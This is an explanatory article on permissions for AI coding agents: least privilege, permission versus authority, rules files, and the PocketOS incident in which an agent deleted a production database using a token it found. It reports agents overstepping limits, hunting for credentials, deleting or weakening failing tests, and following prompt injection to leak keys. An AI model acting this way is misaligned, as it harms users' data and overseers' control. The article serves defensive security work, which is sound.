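# Tool permissions for AI coding agents: least privilege, approval gates and access to infrastructure

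## How a coding agent acts, and why its actions go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to read, write and run software. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs commands and sometimes contacts databases or cloud services until it has a result to return. It usually does this with the developer's own access to those systems. Tool permissions determine which of these actions go ahead, which wait for approval and which are blocked. Much of the advice on setting them is based on least privilege, an old computer security principle that a program should have no more access than its task needs.

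The problem is recent, because earlier programming assistants could not act. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels of autonomy, from L0, which completes the line someone is typing, to L5, which starts maintenance work on its own. Two steps matter most for security. At L3 the agent begins to run commands, so a flaw can reach the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 the person stops approving individual steps and reviews only the outcome, such as a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code), so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it. The levels describe how people use an agent, so the same product can work at L2 when a developer approves every change and at L4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

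### One request, from words to disk

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder and types "fix the failing test". The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot run anything itself. The harness, the program around the model, receives the model's tool calls, checks them and carries them out.

The harness starts by assembling the model's input. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the input in Codex includes general instructions, a definition of each available tool, a description of which folders are writable and when to ask for permission, the current directory and finally the developer's message. The harness sends all of it to an inference server, the program that runs the model on GPUs. The server returns either a message for the developer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or contact a service. Here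 the first tool call probably names the shell tool and gives the command that runs the project's tests, but nothing on the machine has changed yet.

A harness checks the model's request before running it. The deliberately small harness in Li's *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) confirms that the named tool exists and that the arguments have the right shape. If either check fails, the model receives a rejection message and nothing on the machine changes. These checks cover only the form of the call, so a well-formed command to delete the whole project would pass. Li notes that security isolation needs separate mechanisms. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a harness may also add permission checks, policy rules and a pause for human approval before a tool runs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that how actions are reviewed in Claude Code depends on the mode. Manual mode asks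 the developer before file edits and shell commands. Auto mode, now the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions, has a classifier review most actions instead.

Once a call passes the harness's check, the harness has the operating system start the command. The command runs under a user account, normally the one the developer logged in with, and that account's rights determine which files it can open. The harness checks only the line of text that makes up the command, but the operating system must handle everything the command starts. A test command, for example, starts a test runner that executes the project's code, and that code may write files, read settings or open network connections.

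The harness then adds the call and its output to the input and queries the model again. With the error message now in its input, the model may call tools to search the source files, read the relevant one, edit it and rerun the tests. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that point, so a single short request can lead to many decisions.

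An agent's changes to a machine remain after the conversation that caused them ends. Li points out that if a tool changes a file and the harness then fails to save its record of the request, the change stays on disk. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a developer can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic says these snapshots cannot cover databases, APIs or deployments. Limits on actions that affect those systems therefore have to work before the agent acts.

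### The tools and the access behind them

Mainstream harnesses offer much the same tools. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lists file operations, shell commands, web search, page fetching and the management of subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of a job. Many developers add MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard released in November 2024.

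An agent's tools differ greatly in reach. A file edit names one path, which the harness can check against a rule. The shell gives the agent far wider access. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Removing the file-editing tool therefore achieves little if the agent keeps an unrestricted shell, because shell commands can also write files. Web tools bring text written by strangers into the model's input.

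When the agent calls a tool on an MCP server, the harness passes the call to another program, which may have its own access and may run on another company's machines. As of January 2026, Bolin wrote, Codex's sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit what a program can reach, covered only Codex's own shell tool, and MCP servers had to enforce their own limits. Subagents raise a different problem. The main agent writes a subagent's instructions, and they appear to the subagent where a user's message would, so a task that no person asked for can look fully authorised.

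None of these tools would be especially dangerous without the access behind them, and most of that access comes from the developer's ordinary working set-up:

- The login gives the agent's commands the files that the developer's account can open, including any SSH keys (files that prove identity to other machines).
- Environment variables are named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep API keys in them.
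- Configuration files, in the project or the home folder, hold tokens and connection details.
- Cloud command-line tools store a credential after the developer signs in and use it for later commands. An agent can delete a server this way without ever reading the key.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that many developers let agents run with the developer's full permissions and minimal oversight. If such an agent is compromised, it can do as much damage as a compromised workstation. OWASP also recommends moving secrets out of project files and into environment variables or a dedicated store. This helps against a tool that reads files but much less against a shell, which normally inherits the variables. The cheat sheet's separate advice to use short-lived credentials made for one task therefore seems more important.

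A list of permitted tools understates what an agent can do, so it helps to distinguish permission, meaning the tool calls the harness will let through, from authority, meaning every effect the agent can bring about. It is also unsettled whose access an agent should have. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

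### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first problem is overeager initiative, where the agent understands the goal and works towards it but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. This behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like competent problem-solving. OWASP also warns that agents sometimes delete a failing test, or weaken what it checks, to get the test suite to pass.

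An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, though that job might have belonged to someone else. An agent can also make an honest mistake while doing something it wasn't asked to do. In April 2026, an agent wiped the production database of the start-up PocketOS while trying to fix a credential problem unasked. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs) reports that, by the agent's own later account, it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment.

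Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers it away from the user's request. A stranger might open an issue on a public project with instructions hidden in the description. When the developer asks the agent to fix that issue, the hidden instructions enter the model's input alongside the real request. Jha and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that the developer's words, retrieved files and tool output form one sequence of tokens, with no enforced separation between instructions and data. Software projects make this worse because their documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as installation commands, and an agent that ignored all of them would be useless. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of an agent that is summarising one issue, finds that it depends on another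 and reasonably decides to summarise both. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

Models have become much harder to hijack in this way, though the results vary by developer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. With permission checks switched off, injected instructions succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against Anthropic's latest models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, they succeeded in 19.03% of attempts. The testers had tuned these attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapts to the newer ones would probably succeed more often. On a different benchmark, attacks on that older model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after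 100 adaptive attempts.

Resistance to hidden text doesn't help when the user enters the hostile text, which Jha and colleagues call direct injection. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, since the instruction did come from the user.

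The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see this in practice. That is now harder to say of the industry as a whole, because OpenAI has since reported that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in cybersecurity evaluations, took actions misaligned with their assigned tasks and accessed third-party systems. The main model involved was an internal research system, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a released coding agent would do the same. The incident also only partly fits the definition. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary on the July 2026 incident, quotes the patterns OpenAI identified. They include persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, which looks like a much more extreme form of overeager initiative, and agents adopting goals from one another, which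 does not.

Anthropic's findings also don't clearly separate overeager models from misaligned ones. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview found no dangerous coherent goals, but Anthropic had observed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in service of a user's goals, and that studies of the model's internal workings indicate it is aware the actions are transgressive. That awareness is hard to reconcile with the view that a helpful agent merely fails to notice it is crossing a line.

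A limit on tools does not depend on knowing why an agent went wrong. "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action," Anthropic writes. If a credential never enters the agent's sandbox, nothing running there can leak it, whether the trouble began with a careless user, a model's unexpected workaround or an attacker. But this defense covers only actions that cross a limit. An agent that deletes a failing test is making an ordinary edit inside the project. Claude Code's auto mode allows such edits without a classifier check because they can be reviewed in version control, so someone still has to review them.

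### Where a limit can sit

A tool call can be limited at six points along its path. The table lists them in order from the model down. Not every call reaches all six; a file edit, for example, goes no further than the operating system.

| Place | What passes through it | Example of a limit | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The request, files and tool output, as text | Training or instructions against risky actions | Anything the model misjudges |
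| Harness | A tool's name and arguments | A rule that refuses the call or holds it for approval | What a permitted command does once it is running |
| Operating system | File access and new processes | A sandbox that allows writes only in the project folder | Harmful edits inside that folder |
| Network | Connections to outside addresses | A list of permitted addresses | Misuse of a permitted address |
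| Credential | Proof of the right to act | A read-only key that expires within the hour | Use of a broader key left within reach |
| Remote service | Requests to change data or deploy code | A delay or second confirmation before deletion | Harmful requests that look routine |

Limits near the top of the table use the most information about what the user wanted, but they are the least firm. Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on a model as the only point of enforcement because its behaviour is probabilistic, so a check that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Further down, a file permission or an expired key works the same way however persuasive the agent's input was, but neither takes the task into account. Suppose the failing test loads a settings file that points to the production database. A harness rule that allows the test command would not stop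 the test from changing production data, nor would a sandbox that restricts only file writes. Blocking the connection would prevent this, as would a read-only database credential.

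## Permissions, authority and written instructions

An agent's permissions are what the harness lets through, its authority is what it can bring about, and its mandate is what the user has asked for or agreed to. The three often differ. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its user never wanted, and it can have enough authority to delete a company's data while working on a task that needs one file.

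The terms "permission" and "authority" come from research on operating systems. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), define permission as what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the file, Bob has authority to read it but not permission. A coding agent is often in Bob's position. A harness rule may stop it from opening a settings file, but if the project's test program prints those settings when it fails, the agent can still read them in the output.

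A coding agent's authority is everything it could bring about through some finite sequence of calls, starting from the current environment, where the harness permits each call at the moment the agent makes it. The environment includes files, credentials and network connections, and any permitted call may change it in ways that allow further calls. Two modest permissions can therefore add up to a large one. For example, an agent that may edit project files and run the project's tests can run a program of its own choosing by writing it into a test file, although neither permission alone allows this. Authority also depends on the machine, so the same two permissions amount to little in an empty container and a great deal on a laptop that holds a cloud key.

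Nobody can list all these sequences, so people work with upper bounds, of which Miller and Shapiro describe two kinds. The first considers only who may access what and assumes that any program might do anything it is permitted to do. It can reliably rule an outcome out, but otherwise shows only that the outcome may be possible. The second is tighter because it also considers how particular programs behave. For example, a deployment script may hold a key that could delete a database, but anyone can read the script and see that it never does so. A coding agent chooses its commands as it runs, so there is no script to read, and for the agent itself, any outcome the first kind of bound doesn't rule out has to be treated as possible.

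The mandate is harder to determine because nobody writes it out in full. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a position paper from the firm Bluebear Security, assembles it from the user's instructions, tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. This evidence may support a proposed effect, contradict it or leave its status unknown. An effect whose status is unknown needs review but isn't automatically a violation. Approval to use a tool doesn't authorize every effect of using it.

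In one example, three developers had switched off approvals on machines that could reach production databases. Two of their agents then deleted tables in production. The tables were scratch copies that the developers had just made and planned to rebuild, so the deletions were within the mandate and did no harm. But nothing in the set-up distinguished a scratch table from a critical one. The firm keeps the underlying records confidential, so the case illustrates how the terms apply but is not evidence of how common such set-ups are.

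### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An agent has much of its excess authority by default. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. For example, a Unix program requests a file by name, without supplying a credential, and the operating system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under.

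Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the files first and passes only those two to `cat`. `cat` could do its job with no other file access, although on ordinary systems it has the user's full access anyway.

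A coding agent resembles the first command on a much larger scale. The developer describes a task in words, and the agent uses the developer's access to work out which files and services those words refer to. This is convenient, but it makes the access hard to narrow in advance, because nobody yet knows which files a bug involves.

Ambient authority becomes more dangerous when a program acts for several parties. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had let it write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote it using its own write permission.

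Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have solved this, because some users could legitimately write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, which both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

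Prompt injection turns a coding agent into a confused deputy. An attacker who writes a hostile issue can't read the developer's keys, but the agent can, and if it follows the attacker's text, it uses the developer's access on the attacker's behalf. The compiler in Hardy's example at least received the file name in a fixed place, whereas an agent receives its user's request and the attacker's text in one stream. Hardy's remedy only partly carries over. Separate credentials for separate jobs would reduce what an attacker could misuse, but the agent would still choose which credential to use based on the text it had read, including the attacker's.

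### One rule for Python

A developer who is tired of approving test scripts can store an allow rule for every command that begins with "python". In Claude Code, the rule is `Bash(python:*)`. The harness compares each command with the pattern and runs the matching ones without approval.

A rule that lets the agent run Python is a single permission, but a Python program can delete files, start other programs, read environment variables and send data over the network. The rule therefore lets the agent do nearly everything the developer's account can do. It also weakens the developer's other rules, since a rule that refuses the shell's delete command does not apply to a deletion inside a Python program. The remaining limits are those enforced after the permission check, such as a sandbox or a restricted credential. In a disposable container with no network and no keys, the same rule would allow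 little damage.

Narrowing a command pattern reduces an agent's permissions but can leave its authority almost unchanged. A rule that allows only the project's test command matches far fewer commands, but an agent that can also edit the tests can still run any code by putting it in a test.

Broad rules of this kind are common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for the shell by hand. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. It doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The first seems more likely, because the two figures add up to just under 49.5%. In that case, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule had effectively allowed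 every command. Otherwise, about 24% of all active users had done so.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that hand-written rules work badly. Auto mode ignores interpreter rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Shared project files rarely contain permission settings for coding agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%), compared with 33% of the workflow files that control automated builds on GitHub. The agent figure and the comparison are only a rough guide, because some of the agent files, such as instructions for GitHub's Copilot, are prose for the model to read and wouldn't normally contain permission settings.

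### Instructions and rules

Many developers set limits in written instructions. A project may include a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file with a line such as "never run npm publish". This is an instruction, which the model reads and usually, but not always, follows. The developer could also add a deny rule for the same command to the harness's settings. A rule is a check that runs outside the model and gives the same result whatever the model has concluded.

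A permission check is only effective if the agent can't alter it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that an agent able to run commands can change its own rules, and recommends that any service for editing them accept the person's credential and reject the agent's. It also recommends that the harness evaluate prohibitions first, so that no later approval or stored setting can override them. If a project includes rules that allow actions, they should take effect only after the developer has chosen to trust the folder, since a stranger may have written them. Getting all of this right seems hard in practice, as the paper's own harness did not yet evaluate every prohibition first.

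Developers often write an instruction where they would presumably prefer an enforced rule, and in many cases the product gives them no alternative. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) used a model to pick out 870 security instructions from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Yan estimated that Claude Code could enforce 4.4% of them with a built-in control and no extra code if the control had to match the whole instruction, and up to about 16% on looser standards.

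The instruction "Do not run rails credentials" can be written exactly as a deny rule for that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" cannot, because permission rules match commands and file paths and do not inspect what a commit contains. Other instructions depend on circumstances, such as publishing a package only when cutting a release. Yan's sample leans towards small, recent projects, and a team may enforce some of these instructions by other means, such as its own scripts. Still, the mismatch isn't surprising, because people state a mandate in terms of purposes and circumstances, while a permission rule can test only things like command names, paths and addresses.

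*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how well written instructions work by running Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) on small programming projects. Each agent worked with a 278-word rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of similar length. Claude Code completed runs on 20 projects and the others on about 12, and Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests. The vendors' permission prompts were switched off for all runs.

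Three of the agents also met four boundaries, with 15 runs per boundary in each condition:

- a service refused a request, and the project documented an older route marked "do not use";
- the token for the job did not work, and a more powerful one lay in a file the task did not need, alongside instructions for a destructive admin command;
- material that the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address;
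- a project file recommended an invented software package.

For these runs, Dhuri added a line to the rules file that covered the relevant boundary. At the first three boundaries, a gate screened requests to the mock service in runs both with and without the rules file. The gate was a simple filter that blocked a fixed list of requests without using a model.

The rules file had its largest effect outside security. Codex CLI scored 99.0% on the hidden tests when it had no file, but only 67.7% when it had the rules file. For each of the other agents, the difference was under 2.5 percentage points. The file's rules required agents to implement exactly what the task asked, and to require an idempotency key, an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, on any operation that a caller might retry. Codex CLI's code required a key for operations where the task hadn't mentioned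 one, so it failed tests that sent no key. Dhuri had not planned this conflict between the two rules and regards Codex CLI's interpretation as defensible. The result is good evidence that a rules file works as advice, because the effect of the same sentence depended on which agent read it.

The boundary results are more limited. Behind the gate, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the file and 2 with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every request. One result suggests that the file changed behaviour at a boundary. In all 5 runs without a file, and in 4 of 5 with the neutral file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. The rules file told it never to use a credential it had not been given for the task, and the token reached the service in none of the 5 runs with that file. In one of those runs, however, OpenCode tried to use an admin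 token on the destructive route, and the gate stopped it.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with the rules file and those with no file all took place behind the gate at the three service boundaries, so the study doesn't show how often either group would have got through without it. Fifteen runs per condition were too few for the statistical verdicts Dhuri registered in advance, and one person scored all the agents' messages. The gate's perfect record is also partly a result of the design, since Dhuri wrote both the temptations and the list of requests to block.

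Other work that Dhuri cites suggests that written instructions can greatly change what agents do, but that agents don't follow them reliably. In a study by Xu and Wu, adding one sentence to an outdated instruction file raised the share of choices that followed the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov, a tool that turns written instructions into checks outside the model, and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. Instructions are therefore worth writing, but an estimate of an agent's authority should not assume that the agent will follow them.

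### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, tests all of these distinctions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is a post by the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It looked for a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

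One API call deleted the production database and seemed to delete the backups too. Crane says it took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token covered the whole account and that the API deleted the volume at once. The staging task, the token's original purpose and the unrelated file rest on Crane's word. The two accounts also conflict on some points:

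| Point | Crane's post | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token scopes | Railway had none, so every token could do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Lost, because Railway kept them in the same volume | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also held off-site copies |
| Recovery | No answer after 30 hours, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup | Railway recovered the database |

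Press reports also differ on whether the data was fully recovered. Techzine wrote that data from recent months could not be fully recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and quoted Crane's confirmation of the recovery on 27 April. Crane's confirmation deserves more weight because it comes from the customer who had lost the data and had been publicly criticising Railway. Railway has since extended its dashboard's 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its API.

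The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked afterwards why it had acted, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. A model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation, which may not describe what led to the action. The agent also wrote that it had broken the principles it was given. It quoted a ban on guessing and a rule against destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history. The git rule doesn't literally cover a storage volume at a cloud host, but the ban on guessing fits what the agent said it had done. If that ban was in the agent's instructions, as Crane's post implies, then an applicable instruction failed to prevent the deletion.

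There is little sign that a permission check malfunctioned. Crane criticises Cursor's advertised guardrails but doesn't say which approval settings were in force, so it is unclear whether any check should have stopped the command.

The agent clearly went beyond its mandate. It said it had intended to delete a staging volume, but nothing in the task as Crane describes it supported even that. By the standard Salomon and colleagues propose, the status of the intended deletion was unknown at best, and the agent should have asked first.

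The mistake was so damaging because of the authority the agent had. Part of that authority was ambient, since the agent's commands could open an unrelated file simply because the developer's account could. The agent then picked out the token and presented it, so that step didn't use ambient authority in the strict sense. The agent wasn't a confused deputy either, because no outsider had steered it.

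Abdelwahab points out that the API treated the request just as it would one from an automated build. But an automated build runs commands that someone wrote in advance, which limits what it does with a powerful token. Once an agent had the token, only the token's scope and Railway's handling of deletions could have limited it, and neither did that day.

The incident began when the agent breached its mandate, but the failure people could have prevented was giving it access to too much authority. PocketOS could have kept such a powerful token out of the agent's reach, or used a narrower one, without predicting what the agent would do. Limiting authority is not enough for agents whose jobs include deleting volumes, because they need the authority to do so. Whether one of their deletions is right depends only on the mandate, so a person or an automated check has to judge it before the call goes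 through.

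## Least privilege for a single task

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave least privilege its standard form in 1975, when they wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. They stated the principle informally, as a guide for designers, but a harness needs a more exact version.

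A permission set is minimal for a task if the agent succeeds with the whole set and fails when any one permission is removed. A set can meet this definition and still contain a permission that is too broad. Suppose an agent has to run a project's tests, and its only shell permission allows every command. The task fails without that permission, so the set counts as minimal, even though permission to run the test command alone would have been enough.

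A stricter definition also compares what the permissions allow. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) defines the footprint of a set of permissions as the operations it allows. A set is sufficient if its footprint covers every operation in the task. A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set has a smaller footprint contained in its own. By this standard, the rule for every command isn't minimal if the harness can express the narrower one. The footprint includes only what the permissions allow directly, so it measures permission, not authority.

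### Five levels of a grant

A developer can apply the definition to "fix the failing test" at five levels.

| Level | What the task needs | What the agent might have as well |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | File reading, file editing and the shell | Web search, email, a database tool |
| Calls | The project's test command | Any other shell command |
| Arguments | Edits to files in the source folder | Edits to build or deployment settings |
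| Data returned | Test results and error messages | Keys and settings that the test run prints |
| Authority passed to subagents | Running tests, for a subagent that only runs tests | The right to edit source code |

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats the tools an agent can see as temporary authority. An email agent that only summarises a message needs no tool for sending or deleting. The paper's system withholds such tools until the task needs them and a trusted source has authorised them, so text hidden in the message can't trigger them. The system does not prevent the agent from misusing a tool after authorisation or passing it harmful arguments. Hiding tools also does little to restrict a coding agent that keeps an unrestricted shell.

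Many online services check only what kind of call an agent makes. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a bank can ask a user to let an agent make transfers but cannot limit the agent to the payment the user wants. The paper proposes deriving the permission from the task, so that the bank accepts only the accounts and amount that the task implies. The amount can depend on an earlier response, for example when it is a quarter of an account's balance. Nobody could specify a bug fix this exactly, because working out the right edit is the task. A harness can probably set little more than a limit on file paths in advance.

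The arguments an agent passes to a tool can also leak data. In tests of agents on healthcare, legal and other everyday queries, *ToolMinimize* (2026) found an average of 5.88 sensitive items per tool call, of which about 3.7 were unnecessary. A coding agent would make the same mistake if it pasted a whole log into a web search.

Limits on returned data work earlier, because an agent can't leak data it never received. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, also point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that an agent should never pass all its access to a subagent, only the part the subtask requires. Fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in practice, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

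### Why a task can have several minimal sets

Suppose an agent has to read the log of a failed build, and the build service offers only two permissions that allow this:

- "manage builds" covers reading logs, restarting builds and cancelling builds;
- "read everything" covers reading logs, private source code and stored settings.

Either permission is enough, and neither footprint lies inside the other, so both are minimal. The better choice depends on whether the team is more worried about disrupted builds or leaked code. The service could make this choice unnecessary by adding a permission that covers only reading logs. Xu notes more generally that if two footprints both cover a task, so does their overlap, and a permission with exactly that overlap would be smaller than either.

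Real services often lack such a permission. Xu examined Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that authorise each operation. For Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had two or more competing minimal sets of permissions, depending on the type of access. The share was 3.2% for Google's services, which Xu attributes to finer-grained permissions. Xu built the tasks by grouping related operations from the tables, so these rates don't measure how often a working agent has to choose between such sets.

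An agent can read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either the `bigquery` or the `cloud-platform.read-only` permission. The `bigquery` permission allows 286 operations across 10 services, and 144 of them change something. The `cloud-platform.read-only` permission allows 565 operations across 27 services, but only 61 change anything. Even 61 is surprisingly high for a read-only permission, possibly because Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request. A team might prefer `bigquery` if it is worried about leaks, or `cloud-platform.read-only` if it is worried about damage.

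Two minimal sets can also differ greatly in risk. For example, either of two minimal permissions lets an agent list and create the records that give apps access to data. One reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other reaches 11, but Microsoft rates both 4 on its privilege scale of 1 to 4. Most teams would surely choose the second, but a check that tests only whether a grant is minimal accepts either.

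In another experiment, Xu offered six frontier models both minimal and larger grants for Graph tasks and told them to add as little authority as possible. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Benchmarks can miss this problem. ToolPrivBench, for example, discards cases where it is unclear which tool has more privilege.

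An agent can often complete a task in more than one way, so even finer permissions would leave some choices. If a failing test needs data, one plan might use sample records in the project and another might copy records from a staging database. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task could be completed without them. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat minimality as relative to a plan. They suggest that an agent first look for a good enough plan that fits within its existing access, and request more access only if it finds none.

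### Removing one permission and running the task again

One can test whether a set of permissions is minimal by removing one permission and checking whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) applies this test to rule files such as AGENTS.md. A stranger may have written such a file, and it may call for access unrelated to the developer's request.

In one example, a developer wants to rename a function, but the rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. A model translates this instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server. The agent then does the task once with all three permissions and three more times, each with a different one removed. Every run uses the same rule file and a fresh copy of the project. If the renamed code passes its tests both with and without the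 connection, the task didn't need the connection, and Aletheia flags the rule file. Aletheia also checks that each removal reduced the agent's access, because a broader permission might still cover the same file or server.

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 benign ones. The test took an average of 44 seconds and cost about $0.22 per benign file. But Shi and colleagues used only one task, the renaming, and one model, GPT-5.5. A renaming needs so little access that almost any unrelated request will be unnecessary, which makes the attacks easy to catch. A legitimate file that describes how to publish a release could be wrongly flagged for the same reason, so a team would have to test each rule file on the kinds of task it was written for.

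Removing each permission separately, with all the others in place, does not produce a minimal set. If an agent can complete a task with either of two editing tools, Aletheia would classify both as unnecessary, and a developer who removed both would break the task. To reach a minimal set, a tester would have to leave out each permission found unnecessary while testing the rest. The order of removal would then determine which editing tool remained.

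A failed run is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the agent may have chosen a poor plan or run out of time for reasons unrelated to the missing permission. A successful run can show that a task doesn't need the permission, but repeated failures only make it likely that it does.

### Separate grants for the main agent and its subagents

A set of permissions that is minimal for a whole task can be too large for every agent working on it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) illustrates this with a test-fixing task. A main agent assigns the test run to one subagent, the runner, and the source edit to another, the patcher. An attacker has tampered with a test file so that its output includes an official-looking request to replace a signing key in the source code. The runner reads this output. It doesn't need to edit source code, but a policy shared by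 all the agents must allow source edits so that the patcher can fix the bug, so it wouldn't stop the runner from replacing the key. A rule against suspicious-looking files wouldn't help, because the key is in an ordinary source file.

The CapScope harness sets permissions before any agent reads the contents of the project. A separate model call receives only the developer's request and the names of files and folders, and predicts what the task will need. The harness uses this prediction to set the maximum permissions for the whole task. It then keeps a list of permissions for each agent, outside the model's input, and checks every tool call against the list of the agent that made it. The main agent may be able to give the patcher permission to edit source code even if it can't edit the code itself, because the harness checks the permissions it passes on against the task's maximum rather than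 the main agent's own list.

Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with a fixed policy for all tasks, a policy written for each task but shared by all agents, and no policy at all. They ran each arrangement 75 times, with three trials for every combination of five small Python bugs and five places to plant hostile text.

| Arrangement | Attacks that took effect | Successful repairs | Mean time per run |
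|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions per agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

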